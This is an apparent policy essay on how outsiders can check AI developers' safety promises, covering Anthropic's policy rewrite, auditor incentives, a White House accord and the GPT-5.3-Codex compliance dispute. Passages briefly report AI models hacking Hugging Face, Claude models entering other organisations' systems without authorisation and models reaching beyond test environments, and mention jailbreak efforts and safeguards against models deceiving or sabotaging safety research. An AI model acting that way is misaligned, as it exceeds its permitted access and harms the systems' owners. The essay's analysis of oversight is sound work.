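Karnofsky defends the rewrite most fully in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the old promise put pressure on the company's judgement of risk, that its later targets were out of reach, that one company would gain little by pausing alone, and that rigid rules encourage people to satisfy the wording and neglect the purpose. Critics who replied in the comments agreed with more of this than one might expect.

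The Opus 4.6 notice makes the pressure plausible, because pressure could easily influence such a subjective judgement. Opus 4.6 is a fairly mild case, since crossing that threshold would have required a written safety argument and the ASL-3 security standard, not state-proof security. Karnofsky was more worried about higher thresholds, where the company had far more at stake.

Karnofsky grants that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. The new policy also keeps some of the old pressure, since declaring a model "highly capable" can still trigger a delay or an external review. Anthropic has revised the definition of that term more than once. Under version 3.4, one way a model can qualify is by contributing to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If progress merely held steady, the model wouldn't meet this test, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been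 dramatically slower without AI tools. This is a reasonable position, because the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. But an outsider can't tell how much that reasoning shaped the definition and how much the consequences of crossing the threshold did.

The main critic in the comments agreed entirely with Karnofsky about unreachable targets. He had told Anthropic employees for years that no company could protect its weights from state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and he says they dismissed him. He thinks the promise misled people outside the company too, including some who favoured racing China because they assumed China couldn't steal the result. In version 2.2 of the policy, published in May 2025, Anthropic described the required safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky had begun pushing to replace the policy three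 months earlier.

Karnofsky thinks a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. His main example of success is the work on preventing jailbreaks, though critics doubt how much it achieved. One estimated that about ten hours of effort would get a dangerous answer out of any model. Others replied that the critic's example involved a chemical weapon, which the strengthened filters didn't cover. A researcher who had attacked those filters wrote that a later method did work on biological questions but took closer to 40 hours, and that the flaw was then patched.

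Resistance to jailbreaks is a result, whoever is right about the hours. So Karnofsky's argument supports setting targets that a company can reach, but gives little reason to prefer procedures. Anthropic could have replaced state-proof security with a more modest standard and still promised to pause if it missed that standard.

Karnofsky would object that pausing alone does little good. Anthropic also argues in the policy itself that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that a company will probably spend a long time in a "grey zone", where it can neither show that the risk is low nor convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case for low risk. More than nine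 months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Karnofsky expects that pausing in this zone would make a company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

The main critic replied that if Anthropic had only ever meant to pause when others did, the policy could have said so. He regards the change as a broken promise, although the policy always allowed revisions. He also thinks that pausing alone will be right at some point, and urged Karnofsky to publish a private document on when that would be. Another possible answer is that version 2.2 already had an exception for reckless competitors. Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise and invoking the exception when the time came. He decided against it because he expected that nobody would be alarmed and that other companies would learn they could drop such commitments as soon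 as they became inconvenient.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so at least one short delay didn't frighten investors. But delaying a release for six weeks costs far less than halting training for a year or more, which Karnofsky thought the old targets might require.

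Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation that would include speed limits. One reason he gives for opposing a pause is his belief that AI can be built safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Stopping would be drastic, but the trigger for it exists only in the minds of the company's leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

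### Measured and unmeasured work

Karnofsky also argues that people who find a rule unreasonable will work hard to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. He sees some of this in Anthropic's work on the ASL-3 security standard. The company concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These limits make it harder to copy the very large files that hold a model's weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

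The standard economic theory of this problem comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The more the tasks compete for the worker's time and attention, the more harm it does to reward only the measured ones.

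Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth m to the employer, an extra hour of unmeasured work is worth u, and each extra hour of measured work draws k hours away from the unmeasured kind. The gain from one more measured hour is then

m − ku.

In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to this gain, and it is smaller if the measure is noisy. Suppose m is 4 and u is 6. If k is ½, the gain is 1, so a small bonus makes sense. If k is ¾, the gain is −0.5, and a flat salary is better for the employer than any bonus, even if the measurement is perfect. But a flat salary works only if the worker will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus.

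Anthropic's testing schedule shows the effect. The first policy called for a full round of tests every three months. According to the changelog in version 3.4, this forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, so in 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Meeting the deadline was much easier to measure than the quality of the tests. Anthropic also says the three-day delay in 2024 produced better tests. The company has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it matches what the theory predicts.

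Readers of a Risk Report can see when it comes out and how long it is, but not how hard the company looked for bad news. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces the reports to be good. He relies on outsiders comparing companies' reports, and on employees who care about the work. This hope is plausible for Anthropic but weaker for a company with few such employees.

Measured work can also help with unmeasured work, in which case k is negative and rewarding the measured work does extra good. Karnofsky found that writing Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards forced staff to gather scattered information and showed them where their defences were weakest. Afterwards, when someone proposed relaxing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. So a duty to publish can improve safety if people have to investigate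 in order to write the report. It is more likely to do harm if a separate team can write the report while taking time from the people who run the tests.

### When rules about management beat rules about results

Governments face a similar choice when they regulate companies. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compares rules about the results a firm must achieve, the technology it must use and the way it must plan. Rules about results work well when a regulator can measure the results, and rules about technology do when firms are similar enough for one remedy to suit most of them. Coglianese and Lazer argue that when neither is true, it can be better to require firms to study their own risks and plan how to control them.

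Food safety is one of their main examples. An inspector can't test every piece of fish for bacteria, and a method that suits one factory may not suit another. American rules therefore require seafood processors to identify where contamination could get in, set controls at those points, monitor them and keep records.

Much of this applies to AI. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and a list of required safeguards may soon be out of date. Anthropic once planned fixed lists for future models, but now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, citing the second problem.

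But a seafood inspector can visit the factory, read the records and act on what they show. Coglianese and Lazer stress that this kind of regulation involves the government in several stages of a firm's work, and that people often disagree about what good management is. A developer that voluntarily promises to follow a procedure gets the flexibility without the inspector. Anthropic accepts much of this point, since version 3.4 states that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer's theory therefore supports requiring procedures by law more strongly than it supports voluntary promises to follow them.

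### Putting a number on the risk

Some critics want developers to state the risk as a probability. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, urged companies to calculate, before building a highly advanced system, the chance that they would lose control of it. With a number, readers could compare companies, and a developer could not simply call the danger "low" whatever its level. Anthropic's update log describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the policy requires only an overall assessment, which need not contain a number.

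In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that developers should define how much risk is acceptable and use that figure to help set capability thresholds. But they think developers should base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough.

A promised probability is also very hard to check against events. Suppose a developer promises that its models carry no more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, but the true chance is 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 0.99⁵, or about 95%. At the promised limit of 0.1%, it would be 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%. Five years without a catastrophe are thus almost as likely when the risk is ten times the promised limit as when the developer keeps its promise. An observer with no other evidence would need about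 3,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out an annual risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove that a company had broken its promise, because unlikely events sometimes happen to careful companies. If an observer had thought the two levels of risk equally likely beforehand, one catastrophe in a given year would raise the probability of a breach to about 91%, but this evidence would come only after people had suffered the harm the promise was meant to prevent.

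In the small model from the previous section, if outsiders can discover the breach only through a catastrophe, the chance of detection in a year is q = 0.01. With a loss of 20 from being caught, the developer's expected loss from breaking the promise is 0.2 that year. If compliance costs 6 a year, the loss from being caught would have to reach 600 before the developer chose to comply, and a company may not have that much to lose.

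Other industries estimate the risk of a rare disaster by measuring how often the smaller failures that could lead to it occur. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one serious core accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which fail often enough to count. AI developers can't yet do this for the whole path to a catastrophe, partly because nobody knows how often a capable person will try to cause one, or what a model with dangerous goals would do.

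Developers can promise a result for some steps toward harm. A developer could promise that skilled attackers will need at least 100 hours to get detailed help with a biological weapon from a released model. Meeting this target wouldn't prove that the overall risk is low, but outsiders could test it before anyone was harmed. The commenters who disagreed about whether the answer was ten hours or 40 were already arguing over such a figure.

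## Internal and external checkpoints

The public learns little from a target such as 100 hours of resistance to attack until someone runs the test. Unless a law requires an outside evaluator, the developer decides who will run the test when it sets up a checkpoint. It can use its own staff or another organisation, which it normally picks and often pays.

The developer also decides what the reviewer gets to see. A reviewer with an ordinary customer account can test how a finished model answers questions, but needs internal records to check whether the company ran the tests it promised. The reviewer may be free to publish everything or may have to report to the company in confidence. A negative finding may block a release, or it may go to an executive who can ignore it.

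Being generous on one of these points does little good if the developer is strict on another. A reviewer with full access but no right to publish can teach the company's directors a great deal, but the public learns nothing from the review. If a reviewer can publish freely but sees only what customers see, it will mostly find what skilled customers could have found themselves.

### Why developers review their own models

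Internal review is faster than external review because the company's staff already know the model and its testing tools, and they can start work while the model is still training. An outside team first has to negotiate access and learn the model and tools, which takes weeks that a company racing its competitors does not want to lose.

Developers also have secrets to protect. Some evaluators work for several competing developers, so a company may worry that its secrets will leak to a rival. Every extra person with access to model weights gives a thief one more account to break into. A detailed report on how a model helped with a biological weapon might also help someone build one.

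The people who trained a model also usually know best how to draw out its abilities. Even they can fail, as Anthropic did in 2024 when some of its tests left out basic techniques. Outsiders with less access would probably miss more.

Outsiders lose the chance to learn that a reviewer objected. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models. Staff had raised them months before the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that the newspaper relied on company emails in which executives called for faster testing. The public learned of the concerns only after the hack, and only because someone let reporters see the emails.

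Internal reviewers can still stop a model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Halting a launch is expensive, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI's internal checkpoint has some force. But a company is more likely to announce that its reviewers stopped a model than that its managers overruled them. If OpenAI had released the model over its reviewers' objections, the release might have looked the same to outsiders as an approved one.

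### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 combines internal and external review. President Trump signed it with the leaders of six companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign. The two-page text starts from the principle that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four layers of controls and audits.

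Companies must "implement robust internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The controls apply during training and deployment, cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

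The commitment on hacking comes close to promising a result that outsiders can sometimes observe, because the owner of a hacked system may notice the intruder. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that three signatories had recently disclosed problems of this kind. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models reaching beyond their test environments. Read strictly, though, the companies promised only to have controls meant to prevent hacking. If a model breaks into a hospital's network next year, its developer can reply that its controls were robust but failed. Outsiders can't see the monitoring, and "robust" gives them no standard for judging it.

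Each company must empower an internal team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems. An employee could reveal that the team had no real power. Without a leak, outsiders might see job titles on a website, but they couldn't tell whether managers acted on the team's findings.

An independent external auditor or evaluator must then assess whether the controls are operating as intended. But the developer decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to catch half of all dangerous requests, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter works as intended, and a customer might take this to mean that the model is safe. Financial auditors partly avoid this problem by comparing a company's accounts with standards that the company didn't write. The signatories have agreed to meet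 regularly to establish standards and best practices, so AI auditors may eventually have standards to use too, but the companies they audit would be the ones writing them.

An independent **board committee** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and must ensure that the company deals with what they find. This matters because directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, though they may struggle to do so in practice, as the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023 showed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors who oppose him can expect to lose their seats. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the reports, so the public might never hear of a serious breach that an auditor finds.

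The White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation and considers the accord in many ways a positive step. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and the signatories left open the possibility of making it law.

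NPR notes that some of the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. The accord may change little for them, but it gives outsiders one short list for comparing six companies, which is easier than comparing the frameworks each company wrote in its own terms.

### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. In early December, the companies agreed on five with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House published them on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them all.

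| Commitment | Deadline | What outsiders could catch | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | A company that admits it has no team | The team's size and authority, and whether it is new |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | A company that can't name an auditor when reporters ask | The auditor's fee, scope and access, unless someone discloses them |
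| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | A missing roadmap | Whether the work behind it is on schedule |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards | Whether the standards exist and how low the minimum is |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Almost nothing | Whether the committee met, and what it learned |

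The roadmap is the easiest commitment to check because announcements are public. If one of the six companies has announced nothing by New Year's Day, anyone can point it out. But a company could still keep this promise by publishing a single page of distant dates.

The December commitment to form an internal team seems looser than the accord, which calls for a team that checks whether the company's monitoring works. The December version calls for a team that monitors model safety, so a company whose safety staff already test its models could say it had met the deadline without hiring anybody, even if nobody checked the staff's work.

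Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI both have agreements with outside evaluators, and because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", they may be able to cite those agreements and do nothing more. For a company without such an agreement, hiring an auditor is only the first step, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report in 2028.

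The deadlines are also in a slightly odd order, since companies must hire their auditors a month before they need the minimum standards that an auditor would presumably check. Hiring early could help, because an experienced auditor can warn a company that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later be judging its own work.

A company that only "aims" to hold a board meeting has arguably kept its promise even if the meeting never happens, so outsiders have almost nothing to check. The wording may be innocent, because a company that needs to form a new committee may not manage it in eight weeks. But a firm promise to meet by the end of March, and to confirm the date publicly afterwards, would have solved that problem and given outsiders something to check.

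If the task force asks each company for its auditor's name, the contract and the date of the board meeting, it could detect breaches that nobody else can see. But the companies would be answering voluntarily, and everyone else would depend on the task force to announce what it found.

### What counts as independent

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology and security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord's auditing clause requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

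In one of Desai's examples, a developer hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls, and the firm agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report. If the firm also helped design the controls, readers may reasonably doubt its objectivity. If the major risks fell outside the scope, customers may think the report covers far more than it does. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of the assessors' own work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another working auditor asks for rules, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless competitors.

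Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assurance that Desai discusses, as her article discloses, so stricter accreditation rules would probably bring it business. Those rules could also exclude nonprofits like METR, whose staff may know much more about AI models than about audit procedure. Desai accepts that assessments need both kinds of expertise.

But the complaint holds regardless of who makes it. The accord leaves "independent" undefined, and undercutting is a danger when customers can't tell a strict report from a lenient one. A developer choosing between two auditors at the same price would have good reason to hire the lenient one, and auditors would quickly learn this.

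### Access and the right to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have each gone further than the accord requires, on different terms. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports in limited circumstances. When it introduced version 3.0, the company promised to choose reviewers who knew AI safety research well and had no major conflicts of interest. They would see the report with few or no redactions and publicly review its reasoning. Such reviewers are more likely to find weak arguments in a report than to find something Anthropic left out.

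Six METR employees have much broader access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given them access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

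People who work inside a company can come across information that nobody thought to show them. A reviewer who receives only a finished report has to trust that the tests took place as described, while one who can read internal messages may notice that a team skipped a test. This access makes many of the hidden breaches described in earlier sections detectable, including a missed internal deadline or an unannounced change to a safeguard.

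The comparison with bank examiners is somewhat generous to METR. Bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't refuse them entry. METR has no such authority, and its access depends on Anthropic's agreement. Its power comes from what it publishes, and it has been willing to criticise Anthropic. Five days after the announcement, it called an Anthropic risk report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

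OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Having four assessors gives OpenAI a wider range of expertise and makes it harder for one friendly organisation to sway the overall assessment. But because the scope is agreed, the company knows in advance where the assessors will look. An assessor contracted to study a model's behaviour has no particular reason to check whether the company has neglected its security. Delays matter most around a release. A critical report published a month after launch can embarrass the developer, but customers are already using the model by then.

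Both companies have good reason to want redactions, since a report might describe an unpatched weakness in their systems. But readers can't tell whether a deletion protects security or the company's reputation. The assessor can help by stating whether the missing material changed its conclusions, which it can do without revealing the developer's secrets.

### The government's unpublished framework

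The public knows very little about the US government's arrangement for reviewing models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A classified set of tests determines which models qualify as "covered frontier models", and the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the formal decision, as Defense One (2026) reported. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advises companies to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

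Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House in early August but kept the resulting framework private. On 9 September, a coalition of policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework and argued that the government should develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

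There is a good case for keeping some of this secret, because tests of a model's hacking ability may reveal which weaknesses the government knows about, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She points out that export controls have handled the same problem for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that brought a product under the rules but kept its assessment methods secret, so companies could work out their own obligations.

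Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept a promise to take part in government review. If a company releases a model without review, it may have broken its word, or the NSA may have decided that the model wasn't covered. De Mooy suggests that developers that do take part could advertise that their models had successfully completed the review, though nobody outside would know what it involved or whether any model had ever failed it. She proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Publishing these figures wouldn't reveal any test questions.

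The framework is formally voluntary. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and De Mooy argues that an order alone couldn't create it. But in the eight weeks after the executive order, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". A developer that has seen a competitor's models shut down will probably think hard before declining to cooperate.

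| Reviewer | What it can examine | What the public can learn | Who can act on a bad verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with few or no redactions | A public review | Anthropic |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees can | Reports that Anthropic can't veto, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Independent reports, with redactions and possible delays | OpenAI |
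| Auditors under the accord | Whatever the company and the auditor agree | Nothing, unless the company or auditor publishes | The company's board committee |
| US government | Covered models, for up to 30 days before release | Almost nothing | The company, under pressure from a government with other powers |

So the reviewers who can tell the public the most cannot stop a release, and the most powerful reviewer discloses the least. De Mooy also mentions a report that the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments. If the report is accurate, government review has become less useful to outsiders just as it has become more important to developers.

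### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Under all of the private arrangements, the developer chooses its reviewer. Desai's standards would not change that, and even an accredited auditor with open methods can want its client to hire it again next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India.

The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor and paid it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. Roughly half continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

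- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant no longer controlled the money.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay partly to accuracy.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, while the true levels were often well above them. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% actually did. Even if every reported violation was real, auditors reported only about 12% of the plants that broke the limit (7 out of 59).

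Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports, because the same firms with the same equipment reported differently depending on who paid them and whether anyone checked.

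The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. That fits how the regulator set penalties. It reserved the heaviest for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest report.

A simple calculation shows why it matters so much who pays the auditor. Suppose an auditor earns a fee of 1 for each yearly audit and expects to keep a satisfied client for another four years. If a critical report would lose it the client, honesty costs the auditor 4. Suppose also that back-checks catch a fifth of false reports, and that an auditor loses 10 in future work if caught. Lying then costs 2 on average, so the auditor still lies. If a central body assigns and pays the auditors instead, honesty costs them nothing, and the same back-checks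 are enough to deter lying. The experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the changes largely as a package.

More honest auditors also raise q, the chance of detecting a breach in the earlier model. Suppose an auditor notices 80% of a developer's breaches but reports only a quarter of them. Then q is 0.2, and the developer with compliance costs of 6 breaks its promise. If the auditor reports everything it notices, q rises to 0.8 and the developer complies, even though the auditor's technical skill hasn't changed. But honest reporting works only if the report reaches someone who can impose the loss of 20. In Gujarat the report went to a regulator that could shut a plant down, whereas under the accord it goes to a committee of the company's own board.

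### How far the result applies to AI

A developer under the accord picks and pays its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did, and so has much the same reason to prefer a lenient one. The experiment shows how badly such a system can fail, but there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators falsify results. METR has published criticism of a company that gives it access, which suggests the opposite. A small research community whose members know each other's work may punish dishonesty more reliably than Gujarat's audit market did. That protection could weaken if the accord draws large commercial audit firms into the field.

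A bigger difference is that AI models are harder to measure. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's, but two honest teams testing an AI model may get different results because one is better at drawing out the model's abilities, as in the argument over whether a jailbreak took ten hours or 40. If a back-check disagreed with the first audit, the first auditor might have lied, or the two teams might only differ in skill. Punishing auditors for every disagreement would cause the same trouble as the false alarms discussed earlier, and might lead them to copy one another's methods.

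However, some AI audit work is closer to measuring smoke, because a second team can repeat it. The team can rerun a fixed set of questions on the same version of a model, check the date on a test log, or count how many employees have access to the weights. Back-checks could work well for these tasks, which cover many of the process promises in safety frameworks, but would work poorly for an overall judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low.

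Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and enough qualified auditors to share among them. The accord has six signatories, and few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lottery might often give a company the evaluator it would have chosen. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems and earn access to its confidential information, so reassigning them every year would waste much of that effort.

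Central payment is easier to copy. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a body they didn't control could set the fees and choose the auditors from a short approved list, appointing each for several years. A developer could object to an auditor on security grounds but couldn't dismiss one for a critical report. The cost would be trivial for companies of this size, but they would give up the right to choose who examines them, which none of them committed to do in September or December.

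## Developers as judges of their own compliance

Even if every developer had an honest auditor, someone would still have to decide what the developer's promise required and whether the developer had kept it. The auditor would only find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Safety frameworks mostly leave the decision about compliance to the developer, which can then answer an accusation by explaining what it meant by its own words.

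### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), was the first to treat a model as "High" in cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The rating is for models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. It therefore applied the rating as a precaution.

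OpenAI had safeguards against misuse by customers, including a system that monitors conversations for hacking. The dispute is about safeguards meant to keep the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required these for any model rated High in cybersecurity and that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this would also have broken California's new law.

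OpenAI's defence was already in the system card, where the company conceded that the framework's wording is ambiguous and could seem to require the safeguards "for any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". OpenAI wrote that it had meant to require them only when such capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and therefore did not need the safeguards.

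This reading has a sensible basis, because a model that can hack but can't follow a long plan would struggle to escape or to sabotage research without someone noticing. The system card has some evidence that the model was limited in this way. The model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that Irregular, a security firm, gave it.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI admits in the system card that it has no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes, but it also reports there that the model's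 performance in simulated networks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testers found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis.

OpenAI's case is weakest in its use of two standards of proof. It rated the model High for hacking because it couldn't rule that ability out, but for autonomy it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had the ability. Had it been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply the safeguards even under its own reading of the promise.

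The two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done, but disputed whether the framework required it to do more. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this wouldn't adequately protect against the risks of internal use.

Outside reviewers did not settle whether OpenAI had complied with its framework, because ruling on that was not their job. Irregular, Apollo Research and the American and British governments' testing institutes all examined GPT-5.3-Codex or a near-final version, and the British team found a way around its safeguards in about ten hours.

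No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the allegation by early December 2026. California's attorney general, who can enforce the law, would not confirm or deny an investigation to Nolan. He sued OpenAI on 15 November over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face in July, as he announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", so a judge may eventually have to decide what some of those policies required.

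### How the author of a promise wins the argument

Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous contract clause against the party that wrote it, especially in insurance cases, because that party could have written it more clearly. A developer that judges its own compliance with a safety promise can interpret ambiguity in its own favor, so it has less reason to write the promise clearly.

Suppose a developer leaves out a promised safeguard and outsiders notice at once. The safeguard would have cost 6, and the developer would lose 20 if its whole audience concluded that it had broken its word. If three-quarters of the audience accept the developer's interpretation of the promise, or can't tell who is right, the loss falls to 5, and the developer is better off leaving out the safeguard.

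Exact numbers don't always prevent this. The Midas Project describes a rule in xAI's August 2025 framework that barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also done further safety evaluations.

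A developer can also avoid a duty by never announcing that its trigger has occurred. After the Hugging Face attack, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of "Critical" cybersecurity capability, and he asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Critical is a level above High, and the framework requires safeguards to be in place at that level before development continues, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached it.

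Interpretation matters less when the promise is to publish something. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and hadn't done so for its Astra models. OpenAI might still dispute what it had promised, but it could settle most of the dispute by pointing to the published assessments.

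### METR's second opinion on Anthropic

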